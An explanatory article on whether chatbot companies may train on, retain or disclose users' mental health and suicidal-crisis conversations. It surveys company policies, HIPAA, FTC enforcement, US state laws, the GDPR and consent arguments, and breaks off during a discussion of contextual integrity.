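# Should mental health disclosures to chatbots enter training data or legal records?

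## What happens to a mental health conversation typed into a chatbot

People tell general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI about suicidal thoughts, trauma and psychiatric illness. A disclosure is anything a user tells a chatbot about their own mental health. A crisis conversation is one in which the user shows signs of suicidal intent, self-harm, psychosis or mania. The company that runs the chatbot stores the user's messages and the chatbot's replies in a chat log.

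Should companies use the stored text as training data, meaning text or ratings used to change a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds)? Should courts, litigants and police be able to obtain it? Health privacy law settles less of this than many users might expect, because HIPAA, the main US statute, applies to health plans, most health care providers and their contractors, and a general-purpose chatbot company is usually none of these.

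### How common these conversations are

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

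The Decoder, a technology news site, calculated that among roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares amount to about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal intent and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the October rate, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of suicidal intent, but the rate may have changed since then.

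To get its figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what signs of each condition look like in a conversation, checked its definitions with outside experts, and estimated how often those signs appear in real traffic. It warned that the estimates may change materially, because small differences in method change the result a lot when something is this rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector catches 99% of users with suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 1,500 of a million users have such conversations, the detector flags 1,485 of them, along with 9,985 of the other 998,500 users. About seven in eight flagged users would be false alarms.

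OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the true share is above or below 0.15%. No one can work out from a weekly rate how many different people have such a conversation over a year.

### One deleted chat, step by step

A hypothetical adult in the United States has a free ChatGPT account and has never changed its settings. Late one night she describes a suicidal crisis to the chatbot, and the next morning she deletes the chat.

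Her messages go to OpenAI's systems, and under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* the chat stays in her account until she deletes it. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), the company also collects her IP address, general location, device details and the date and time of each request, along with the name, contact details and date of birth attached to her account.

While she types, software checks what she writes. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its services for misuse, and it lists preventing harm to users among its reasons for processing personal data. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), in September 2025 the company began moving some conversations with signs of acute distress to a "reasoning" model, which it said applies safety guidelines more consistently. This requires a classifier, a program that sorts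 text into categories, to run during the conversation. A parent with a linked teenage account can also receive an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact to be alerted. The woman in the example has set up neither.

A person may also see the chat. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may open user content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a fault in the product, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve model performance. The list has no separate reason for a user in crisis, although OpenAI adds that it may send selected portions of content to contractors for data annotation and safety purposes. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed or used, but someone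 in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to have looked that up.

OpenAI may also select the chat for training because she did not change her settings. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* lists this as the default for individual accounts. The opt-out applies only to new conversations, so turning it on the next morning would not exclude the previous night's chat. If she had pressed the thumbs-down button under a reply, OpenAI could have used the entire conversation for training even if she had already opted out.

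OpenAI disconnects chats from user accounts and filters out identifying information before training on them. In an outline of its privacy work, OpenAI (2025) described a tool called Privacy Filter that finds and masks details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses in training data. This process, called de-identification, removes or replaces the details that show whose record it is.

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from her account at once and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for chats it has already de-identified and disconnected from the account, and for anything it must keep for security or legal reasons. Whether a copy remains therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI had already processed the chat for training when she deleted it. OpenAI does not state on its retention page how soon after a conversation it does this,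 so the user cannot tell from the published rules whether she deleted the chat in time.

ChatGPT can also save details about a user, which OpenAI calls memories, and draw on them in later chats. OpenAI lists deleting a saved memory as a separate control from deleting a conversation. If ChatGPT saved a note about the crisis that night, she would need to delete it separately.

### Training, testing and other uses

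When a company says it may "use" a chat, it can mean several quite different things, and only some of them alter a model.

Developers first pretrain a chatbot's model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that actually comes next. OpenAI said in its 2025 outline that it trains primarily on public data and data from partnerships, which does not rule out other sources, and it mentioned ordinary users' contributions at a later stage. If a crisis conversation did go into pretraining, the model would be trained to predict the user's own sentences.

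In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on prompts paired with good replies. A crisis message could be the prompt, and a clinician could write the reply. OpenAI has hired clinicians to write ideal responses to mental health prompts. Google does something similar with real chats. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), reviewers judge whether Gemini's responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Developers usually train the model to reproduce the reply, not the user's message, but the message must still be in the dataset.

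Preference training adjusts a model towards replies that people or another model rated higher. In a common version, raters compare two replies to the same message, developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices, and they then train the chatbot's model further to produce replies that the second model scores highly. OpenAI gets its feedback from hired trainers, employees, outside testers and users whose settings allow it, so it could include a rating from the user in the example. Good ratings are hard to get for mental health conversations, even from professionals. Clinicians who graded replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

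To evaluate a model, developers give it test conversations and score its replies. This does not change the model's parameters. OpenAI ran automated tests on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The tests rated 91% of replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 as compliant with the company's guidelines, compared with 77% for the previous version. A company could use crisis conversations only for tests like this and never train on them, but it would still have to store them.

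Safety monitoring involves sorting live chats, as in the switch to a reasoning model. This is separate from training in principle, but the classifiers that sort the chats must themselves be trained. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, lets users decide whether their chats help to improve its models. But according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations its systems flag for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which detects and acts on breaches of its rules. A crisis conversation could therefore help train a classifier even if the user had refused ordinary training.

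Memory and personalisation features use what a person has told the chatbot to shape its later replies to that person. The system retrieves saved details or earlier chats and adds them to the text the model processes before it replies. This does not change the model's parameters, so details of one person's crisis do not reach other users this way.

Advertising can draw on the same stored chats. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States for users of its Free plan and its low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says the company selects them partly from the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, from past chats and memory. It also says that OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about mental health and does not give advertisers the chats. The page does not say whether a mental health conversation could influence an advertisement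 next to a later chat about another subject, such as holidays.

### What the companies' policies allow

The four largest consumer services in this comparison differ most in what happens to a chat after someone flags, reviews or rates it. The table draws on the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documents already named, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Meta's account of training data, and Meta's (2025) announcement about using AI chats for advertising. Meta's retention wording comes from its privacy policy, as recorded in 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks policy changes.

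| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | On by default | Depends on a setting | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Yes |
| Opt-out | In settings or the privacy portal; covers new chats | In settings; covers future training on old and new chats | Turn off Keep Activity; covers future chats | None given in Meta's account of its training data |
| Normal retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat; de-identified training copies up to 5 years | 18 months, which the user can change; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | As long as Meta needs it, decided case by case |
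| Flagged or reviewed chats | Longer where OpenAI bans content or an account; no fixed period | Chats up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years | Chats seen by human reviewers up to 3 years, even after the user deletes them | An "extended period" in some cases; no fixed period |
| Chats sent as feedback | Whole conversation may go to training, even after an opt-out | Whole conversation kept up to 5 years; may go to training | Kept up to 3 years after review; may go to training; with Keep Activity off, includes the last 24 hours of chats | No separate rule given in Meta's account of its training data |
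| Advertising | Yes on Free and Go plans; no ads near mental health topics | Not covered in Anthropic's retention and training pages | Chats not used to show ads | Yes since 16 December 2025; health topics excluded |

What happens to the deleted chat depends on the company. On Gemini, a reviewer might have received it before morning. Deletion would then not remove the reviewed copy, which Google disconnects from the account and keeps for up to three years. On Claude, deletion keeps the chat out of future training, but Anthropic does not remove it from training runs already in progress or models it has already trained. If Anthropic's automated systems had flagged the chat as a breach of its usage policy, the two-year and seven-year periods would apply. Describing one's own suicidal thoughts is not obviously a breach, and Anthropic does not explain on either page which crisis conversations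 its systems flag. That omission matters because false alarms are likely when systems try to detect rare events.

Meta's rules are the hardest to determine. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta let only users in Brazil and Europe opt out of training, though anyone could delete their conversations with its chatbot. Meta has used people as well as software to review AI chats since at least 2023, according to its *Privacy Matters* (2023). In May 2026, Good Morning America reported that Meta was adding an incognito mode for AI chats on WhatsApp. In this mode, Meta does not save messages by default and says it cannot access them.

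TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reported that users could not opt out of the change, though Meta pointed them to controls for adjusting the advertisements and posts they see. Meta promised not to use conversations about health to show advertisements. But the change also covers recommended posts and videos, and Meta made no such promise about those in its announcement, so a conversation about depression might affect what appears in a user's feed.

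King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University made a more systematic comparison in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. They collected 28 documents from six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), mostly as they stood in May 2025, and coded them by hand using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. They concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic was the last to adopt this default, announcing in August 2025 that it would drop its rule of training only on the chats of users who had explicitly agreed. Business customers' chats were mostly left out of training by default.

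King and colleagues note that chats can reveal the context of a health disclosure. A form might record that a person has HIV, but a chat may also reveal how they caught it, because users explain their situation to get help. The study found that only Microsoft described removing identifying and sensitive details from chats before training, and King and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, since the rest of the story can still identify a person. They cite a Business Insider investigation in which contract workers reviewing chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one user from the material.

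King and colleagues classified Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping at least some chats indefinitely. They also found that the companies spread their rules across many pages, so a reader of OpenAI's main policy would have needed at least five more documents to learn all of them. None of the policies made clear whether or when the company unlinks a stored chat from the user's identity, which the woman who deleted her chat would need to know.

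King and colleagues could not count how many chats of any kind go into training, because privacy policies set out what a company permits itself to do, often with the word "may". They based their finding about Amazon on a notice in its chatbot's interface, because Amazon's written policies did not mention training. Companies also keep changing these documents. OpenAI now states, in a help article separate from its privacy policy, that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training datasets. On 11 September 2026, ConductAtlas recorded a further revision of the privacy policy, which added that OpenAI collects the advertising history and interests of Free and Go users.

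### When someone outside the company wants the chat

So far only the company and its contractors have handled the conversation. Lawsuits and criminal investigations can bring in others.

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. If the user were in a custody dispute or had a claim against her employer, for instance, the other side might ask for her chats. A litigation hold is a duty, sometimes set by court order, to keep material that may be evidence, even if a company would normally delete it. If a hold covering the example chat reached OpenAI before it had finished deleting the chat, OpenAI would have to keep it beyond the usual 30 days. OpenAI came under such an order in 2025, in litigation with The New York Times, and told customers that the order did not change their choices about training. A chat can therefore be kept as evidence without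 ever becoming training data, and a company can also delete the log of a chat it has already trained on.

Police can ask a judge for a warrant, an authorisation to search for or seize particular material. In the United States they must first show probable cause, reasonable grounds to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. An evidentiary privilege, by contrast, keeps certain confidential communications out of evidence even when they are relevant. The best-known examples cover what clients tell their lawyers and what patients tell their psychotherapists.

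OpenAI's US privacy policy allows it to share personal data, including a user's interactions with its services, without a court order in some cases. It may give this data to government authorities or other third parties when it believes in good faith that the law requires it, or to protect the safety of its users or the public. The safety provision could plausibly cover a suicidal crisis.

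## What health privacy law covers and what it leaves out

HIPAA's protection depends mostly on who holds the information and why, and much less on how sensitive it is. If the woman who described her suicidal crisis to ChatGPT had said the same thing to a therapist at a local clinic, HIPAA would probably limit what the clinic could do with its record of the conversation, but it would not limit what OpenAI could do with the chat.

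### Who HIPAA binds

HIPAA's privacy rules bind "covered entities" and their "business associates". The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, lists the covered entities: health plans, clearinghouses (which convert billing data between formats), and health care providers who send health information electronically in certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. A therapist who takes only private payments and never sends an electronic claim may therefore fall outside HIPAA, although state law and professional rules still require confidentiality.

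A business associate is an outside company that handles patient information for a covered entity. *Who must follow HIPAA*, a federal guidance page, gives claims processing as an example. The covered entity and the outside company must have a contract that limits how the company uses the information. A company that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate does not have to comply with HIPAA, according to *Covered Entities and Business Associates*, a guide from the federal health department (HHS).

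"Protected health information" is, broadly, health information that identifies a person and that a covered entity or business associate holds. Under the definition reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a health care provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse must have created or received the information, and it must relate to a person's physical or mental health, care, or payment for care. A message to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, stored under the user's name and email address, relates to the user's health and identifies her. But the definition does not cover it, because OpenAI does not receive it as a provider, plan, employer or clearinghouse.

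Under HIPAA, a clinic may use protected health information for treatment, payment and "health care operations", such as reviewing the quality of its care, without asking the patient each time. For most other purposes, including selling the information, it needs the patient's written authorisation. According to *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), a privacy group's submission to HHS, the same limits apply when a clinic puts patient information through an AI system. HIPAA no longer applies once the clinic has de-identified the information to HIPAA's standard, so the clinic could then give it to an AI developer for training without asking its patients.

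Patients cannot sue under HIPAA. HHS and state attorneys general enforce it.

### Psychotherapy notes

HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which it defines narrowly as a mental health professional's notes on what people said in a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the patient's record. The definition excludes prescriptions, session times, test results, and summaries of the patient's diagnosis, symptoms or progress.

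A clinic needs the patient's authorisation for most uses of psychotherapy notes, including most uses by other clinicians treating the same patient. Without authorisation, the therapist who wrote the notes can use them for treatment, and the clinic can use them to teach its own trainee therapists and to defend itself if the patient sues.

A chat log is unlikely to meet HIPAA's definition of psychotherapy notes, even when a clinic runs the chatbot, because software records the patient's words and no professional writes the notes or keeps them separate from the rest of the medical record. The full transcript of a crisis conversation would usually get only HIPAA's ordinary protection, which is weaker than the protection for a therapist's private notes about the same crisis.

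### Three chatbots under the same test

A hospital offers its patients a chatbot that runs on another company's model, and one patient types that she is thinking about suicide. The hospital is a covered entity because it bills insurers electronically, and the AI company is a business associate because it handles the message for the hospital. The message is protected health information, and the company cannot use the identifiable version to train its own general-purpose model without the patient's authorisation. If its contract with the hospital allows it to de-identify messages, it could train on the de-identified version.

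A licensed therapy practice runs an app in which patients write to a chatbot between sessions. If the practice sends electronic claims to insurers, HIPAA applies much as it does to the hospital. If patients pay by card and the practice sends no insurance transactions, HIPAA may not apply at all, even though its therapists are licensed. Patients would then depend on state law and the therapists' professional duties. They might not know which kind of practice they were using, because the two apps could look identical.

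When someone describes their mental health to a general chatbot on a personal account, no covered entity is involved, and the chatbot company is not working for one. In *AI Therapy*, the law student Oswalt cites legal scholar Delaram Rezaeikhonakdar's 2023 argument that AI developers may escape HIPAA because their activities do not make them business associates.

If a user pastes a letter from her therapist into a chatbot, HIPAA still protects the clinic's copy but not the copy she gave to the chatbot company. If the therapist had pasted in the letter to get help with a summary, the therapist could have violated HIPAA, unless the practice had a suitable contract with the company.

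### When a court wants the clinic's record

HIPAA allows a clinic to disclose patient information in response to a court order, but only the information that the order expressly covers. If a lawyer sends a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, without a judge's order, the clinic may comply once it has satisfactory assurance that the lawyer has made reasonable efforts to notify the patient or to obtain a qualified protective order. A qualified protective order bars the parties from using the records outside the case and requires them to return or destroy the records when the case ends.

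Police can get records with a warrant or a grand jury subpoena, among other routes. A clinic may disclose information when it believes in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat to someone's safety. A court can also order the disclosure of psychotherapy notes.

Federal law is stricter about records of drug and alcohol treatment. In general, no one can use records from federally assisted programmes against a patient in court without the patient's consent or a special court order.

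In court, HIPAA's main protection for the clinic's patient is procedural, in that she should get notice or a protective order before a lawyer obtains her record with a subpoena but no court order. HIPAA gives the ChatGPT user no such right, although a judge can issue a protective order in her case and other laws restrict what online services may disclose. The patient may also be able to rely on psychotherapist privilege, an evidence rule separate from HIPAA.

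### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against many companies that HIPAA does not cover. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

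If a company promised not to train on mental health chats and then did, the FTC could bring a deception case. The agency would have more trouble with a company that trains by default and discloses this, as OpenAI does. It could argue that the practice is unfair because a person in a suicidal crisis shouldn't be expected to look for the opt-out first. The company would probably reply that the opt-out is available to everyone and that training on a filtered chat caused the user no substantial injury.

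The FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that matched customers with licensed therapists, is the closest precedent for mental health data. To sign up, people answered a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts. BetterHelp promised to keep their health information private except for limited purposes such as counselling.

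According to the FTC's complaint, BetterHelp then shared email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information with Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. In 2017 and 2018 it uploaded the email addresses of more than seven million users and visitors to Facebook, and Facebook matched more than four million of them to its accounts. An address's presence on BetterHelp's list could reveal that the person had sought therapy, even though an email address alone is not health information.

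BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, which the FTC set aside for partial refunds to customers. The FTC's order, which became final in July 2023, bars BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising and from sharing other personal information to target people who have already visited its site or used its service. BetterHelp must also get express consent before disclosing personal information to certain other companies, ask companies that received the data to delete it, and limit how long it keeps personal and health information.

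The FTC's order binds only BetterHelp, and the case was about advertising and broken promises. It would not stop another company from training on chats if it told users it was doing so. In some other cases, the FTC has gone further and ordered companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data.

The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers certain health records held outside HIPAA. It applies mainly to companies that offer personal health records, which are electronic records that can draw information from more than one source and are mainly for the individual's own use. In 2024 the FTC amended the rule to make clear that it can cover health apps, including mental health apps. The amended rule also makes explicit that disclosing data without the person's authorisation can be a breach, even if no one has hacked the company. After a breach, the company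 must notify the people affected, the FTC and sometimes the media.

The case for applying the rule to a general chatbot is stronger when the chatbot connects to a user's medical records or fitness tracker than when the user only types messages. If the rule did apply, a company that sent crisis chats to an advertiser without authorisation would have to report it. Using the chats to train the company's own model would not obviously count as a breach, because no outsider would necessarily acquire them. The required notice also comes after the breach, so it is of limited use to someone who never wanted the company to share the conversation.

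In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies use or share personal information from users' conversations. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which does not require it to accuse any company of breaking the law. *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* (2026), an overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells, mentions the FTC's 2025 activity but reports no result from it. According to the overview, Kentucky's attorney general brought the first enforcement action against a major companion chatbot provider in January 2026, partly over claims that chatbots gave minors mental health advice without a professional degree.

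### State laws that limit the use of data

Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, comes closest to protecting a disclosure to a general chatbot. It covers personal information that can reasonably be linked to a consumer and identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health status. It applies to companies that do business in Washington or offer products to people there, whether or not they market themselves as health services. It also covers health information that a company infers from other data, so a classifier's prediction that a user is suicidal could qualify.

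Under the Act, a company may collect this information only with the user's consent for a stated purpose, or as far as necessary to provide a product or service the user asked for. "Collect" includes retaining and otherwise processing data. OpenAI has to process a message to answer it, but it does not have to train a future model on that message. On that reading, training needs consent, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The Act does not cover properly de-identified data, so a company could try to avoid the consent requirement by de-identifying the chats first. Its success would depend largely on whether its filtering prevented anyone from linking the chats to the user.

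People in Washington can bring claims through the state's Consumer Protection Act, but they must prove an injury to their business or property. Someone distressed or humiliated to learn that a company had trained on her chat might have no claim, even if the company broke the law. The state attorney general can sue without her. Nevada has a similar health data law, but individuals cannot sue under it.

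Other states have general privacy laws that give extra protection to sensitive information, but some define health data more narrowly. Virginia's law, for example, covers a mental or physical health diagnosis. A message such as "I can't cope any more" might reveal a great deal about someone's mental state without revealing a diagnosis.

California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act restricts health care providers, health plans and their contractors. It also treats some businesses as providers even if they employ no doctors or therapists. According to the text of the Act reproduced in *AB 1979* (2026) on GovBuddy, a legislation-tracking site, these include any business that offers a "mental health digital service" to help people manage their information or to diagnose, treat or manage a condition. An app or website qualifies as such a service only if it collects information about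 a consumer's inferred or diagnosed mental health or substance use disorder, markets itself as facilitating mental health services, and uses the information to facilitate those services.

A therapy app that advertises help with depression could meet all of these conditions. A general chatbot that people use for the same purpose might not, because its maker does not market it that way, so two users who type the same words could get different protection.

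California's governor signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026. The law, which will probably take effect in January 2027, adds "health care chatbots" to the Act. According to GovBuddy, the definition again depends on whether the company markets the system as facilitating or supporting health services. If a company launched a separate health version of its chatbot, the Act might therefore cover that version but not the ordinary chatbot.

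Businesses covered by the Act may not share, sell or otherwise use medical information for purposes unnecessary to a patient's care, unless the patient authorises it or another exception applies. This restriction could rule out training a general-purpose model on identifiable conversations. But the Act also requires providers to disclose records in response to a court order, a valid subpoena or a search warrant.

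The California Consumer Privacy Act lets Californians who use general chatbots ask a large company to delete their personal information and limit some uses of sensitive information. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a new law, SB 923, extends the right to delete to information that a business collected about a consumer from other sources, not just from the consumer herself. This changes little for a crisis chat, because the user provided that information directly. Consumers can sue under the Act over certain data breaches, but not simply because a company trained on their chats.

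Utah took a more direct approach in 2025 with HB 452. The *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, says the law bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing identifiable health information they gather from users, and restricts advertising during conversations. The law covers a chatbot if its supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. A ChatGPT user could argue that the law applies on the second ground, but the chatbot must also hold conversations similar to confidential talks with a licensed therapist. HB 452 does not directly stop a supplier from training its own model on what users type.

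The table compares these laws with SB 243, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots.

| Law | Training | Sale and sharing | Retention | Disclosure to courts | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington: My Health My Data Act | Needs consent unless necessary for a service the user requested | Consent for most sharing; signed authorisation for sale | Needs consent or necessity; users can demand deletion | Creates no privilege | Consumers with an injury to business or property; attorney general |
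| California: Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | Limited to purposes necessary for care, unless the patient authorises more or an exception applies | Same limits | Secure storage and disposal; no general time limit | Requires disclosure under a court order, valid subpoena or warrant | Patients, in some cases; public prosecutors |
| Utah: HB 452 | No direct limit | Bars both for identifiable health information, with exceptions | No general time limit | Creates no privilege | State authorities |
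| California: SB 243 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | People injured by a violation |

### Chatbot laws that mostly require safety notices

SB 243 illustrates a common complaint about chatbot laws, which is that they require notices and safety procedures but let companies decide what to do with the data. According to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*, SB 243 requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to follow safety rules with people who show signs of mental distress or suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without identifying users. The law does not limit training on the conversations or selling them.

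SB 243 may lead companies to examine disclosures more closely. A company cannot show a crisis hotline to someone with suicidal thoughts unless its software detects them, and it cannot count referrals without keeping some record. The law protects users' identities in the reports on these referrals but doesn't limit how long companies can keep the underlying chats.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) supports the complaint about early laws in general. It says SB 243 and New York's S-3008C focused on telling users they were talking to AI and on basic safety measures. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, in its August 2026 list of enacted laws, records only one kind of requirement for Maine's LD 1727, which is telling people that the chatbot is not human. Utah's HB 452 is an early exception because it limits the sale and sharing of user data.

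State legislators proposed more ambitious bills in 2026. The November version of the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), some bills would require companies to collect less data or encrypt it, while others would ban them from selling chat logs or using what people type for advertising. A smaller group, including bills from Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont, would restrict training on minors' data.

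None of those three states is among the 15 with enacted laws on Gluck and Fryc's August list. This suggests that a limit on training is harder to pass than a safety notice, but the test is rough because legislators elsewhere may have added training limits to a bill before passing it. Even the bills in that smaller group would have left most adult users' chats available for training.

Some states regulate the service instead. Hogan Lovells lists California, Illinois, Nevada and Utah among the states that restrict or prohibit mental health services from unlicensed providers. Such a rule can stop a company from selling a chatbot as a therapist, but people can still tell a general chatbot about their suicidal thoughts, and the company can store what they say.

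California's SB 903 would have combined rules on AI therapy with a clause on data. The Senate approved the final version 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The legislature could override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but overrides are rare.

The bill's data clause, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have barred companies from sharing, selling, storing or training models on data from psychotherapy "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law". Companies already have to obey applicable law, so the clause would have named training without setting a new limit on it. The clause would probably not have covered a private crisis conversation with ChatGPT either, because the bill defined psychotherapeutic communication as taking place in a clinical or professional setting. If the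 governor had signed the bill, it would have changed much more for therapists who use AI than for people who use a chatbot instead of a therapist.

WilmerHale notes that another California law from 2026, SB 1119, lets a child sue for actual harm caused by violations of its companion chatbot rules.

### The European Union starts with the type of data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects information about a person's mental health whether a therapist or a chatbot company holds it. Article 9 treats "data concerning health" as a special category and bans processing it unless an exception applies. A user's statement that she is suicidal would normally qualify as health data, and both storing it and training on it count as processing.

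Article 6 of the GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for processing any personal data, such as consent, a contract with the user, or the company's legitimate interests. To process health data, the company also needs an exception under Article 9.

AI developers often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for training. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this can be lawful. The developer must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not override it. If a company says it wants its chatbot to respond better in a crisis, a regulator could ask whether invented conversations or fewer real ones would be enough, and whether users would expect the company to train on their messages.

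Legitimate interests are not an exception under Article 9, so a company cannot rely on them alone to use a crisis conversation. The most obvious exception is explicit consent. A setting that is on by default does not provide it, because consent under the GDPR requires a clear action by the user. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice of the EU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, Article 9's ban applies to the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item, unless an exception applies.

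The company could still defend itself by making the data truly anonymous, which requires more than removing names but would take the data outside the GDPR. It could also rely on an exception for scientific research, if EU or national law allows it. Article 9 has another exception for health care by professionals with a duty of secrecy. This lets a therapist keep records without asking for explicit consent, but it does not fit an ordinary chatbot company.

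EU law does not keep these conversations out of court either. Article 9 of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary for legal claims or for courts acting judicially, and a company can refuse to delete data it needs for a legal claim. But individuals have a stronger right to sue than they do in Washington. They can claim compensation for non-material damage, which can include distress, if they prove that a GDPR violation caused it.

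Italy's privacy regulator applied the GDPR to Replika, a companion chatbot made by the US company Luka. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In its final decision in April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million. The regulator found that Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for its processing when the 2023 order took effect, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no working age checks even though it said minors could not use the service.

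The regulator opened a separate investigation into whether Luka could train on users' conversations, a question the fine did not settle. It asked what data Luka had used to develop and train the model behind Replika, what legal basis it had, and whether it had anonymised the data or replaced users' identities with codes.

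## The case for keeping crisis conversations out of training data

Some privacy researchers and clinicians want chatbot companies to keep crisis conversations out of training data even where the law allows their use. Jennifer King (2025), who led the Stanford comparison of six developers' policies, told a US House subcommittee in *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* that developers should by default remove entire chats containing sensitive content such as health issues. She also said companies should stop automatically opting users in to training.

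John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, asked for less at the same hearing. He said that people should give explicit informed consent if their mental health data trains AI, "not a checkbox buried in the terms and conditions" (Scripps News, *Lawmakers press tech and health experts on AI safety and data privacy*). In *A Health Privacy ‘Check-Up’*, Geoghegan and Winters (2025), of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America, say the law should limit companies to the data they need for a specific purpose.

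Torous's rule would allow a company to train on a crisis conversation if the user had knowingly agreed. King's rule would keep the conversation out even if the user had left the general training setting on.

### The consent argument

1. A company should train on a disclosure only if the user has agreed to it.
2. Agreement counts only if the user understands what she is agreeing to and could reasonably refuse.
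3. Hardly anyone reads the terms, and a person in a crisis is in no state to weigh them.
4. So companies have no real agreement to train on most crisis conversations.

Chatbots' conversational style may make users even less likely to think about the terms. Anvari and Wehbe (2025) argue in *Therapeutic AI and the Hidden Risks of Over-Disclosure* that this style can create a false sense of privacy. In their studies of mental health education tools, people shared sensitive details unrelated to their main concern.

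The third premise combines two complaints that support different rules. The first is that clicking through terms is not consent. If that is right, a company has no consent to train on chats about recipes either, which is a reason to make all training opt-in. The second complaint, that people in a crisis cannot weigh a privacy setting, applies only to some chats. But someone who cannot weigh the setting during a crisis may be able to a week later, which supports asking them then and leaving the chat out of training data until they answer.

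Eysenbach (2025) points out in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* that ethics boards routinely waive consent for medical studies of de-identified data. But he adds that many companies have no such board to assess the risk.

### Contextual integrity

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting where someone shared it. The theory describes each flow by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the conditions under which it passes from sender to recipient (the "transmission principle").

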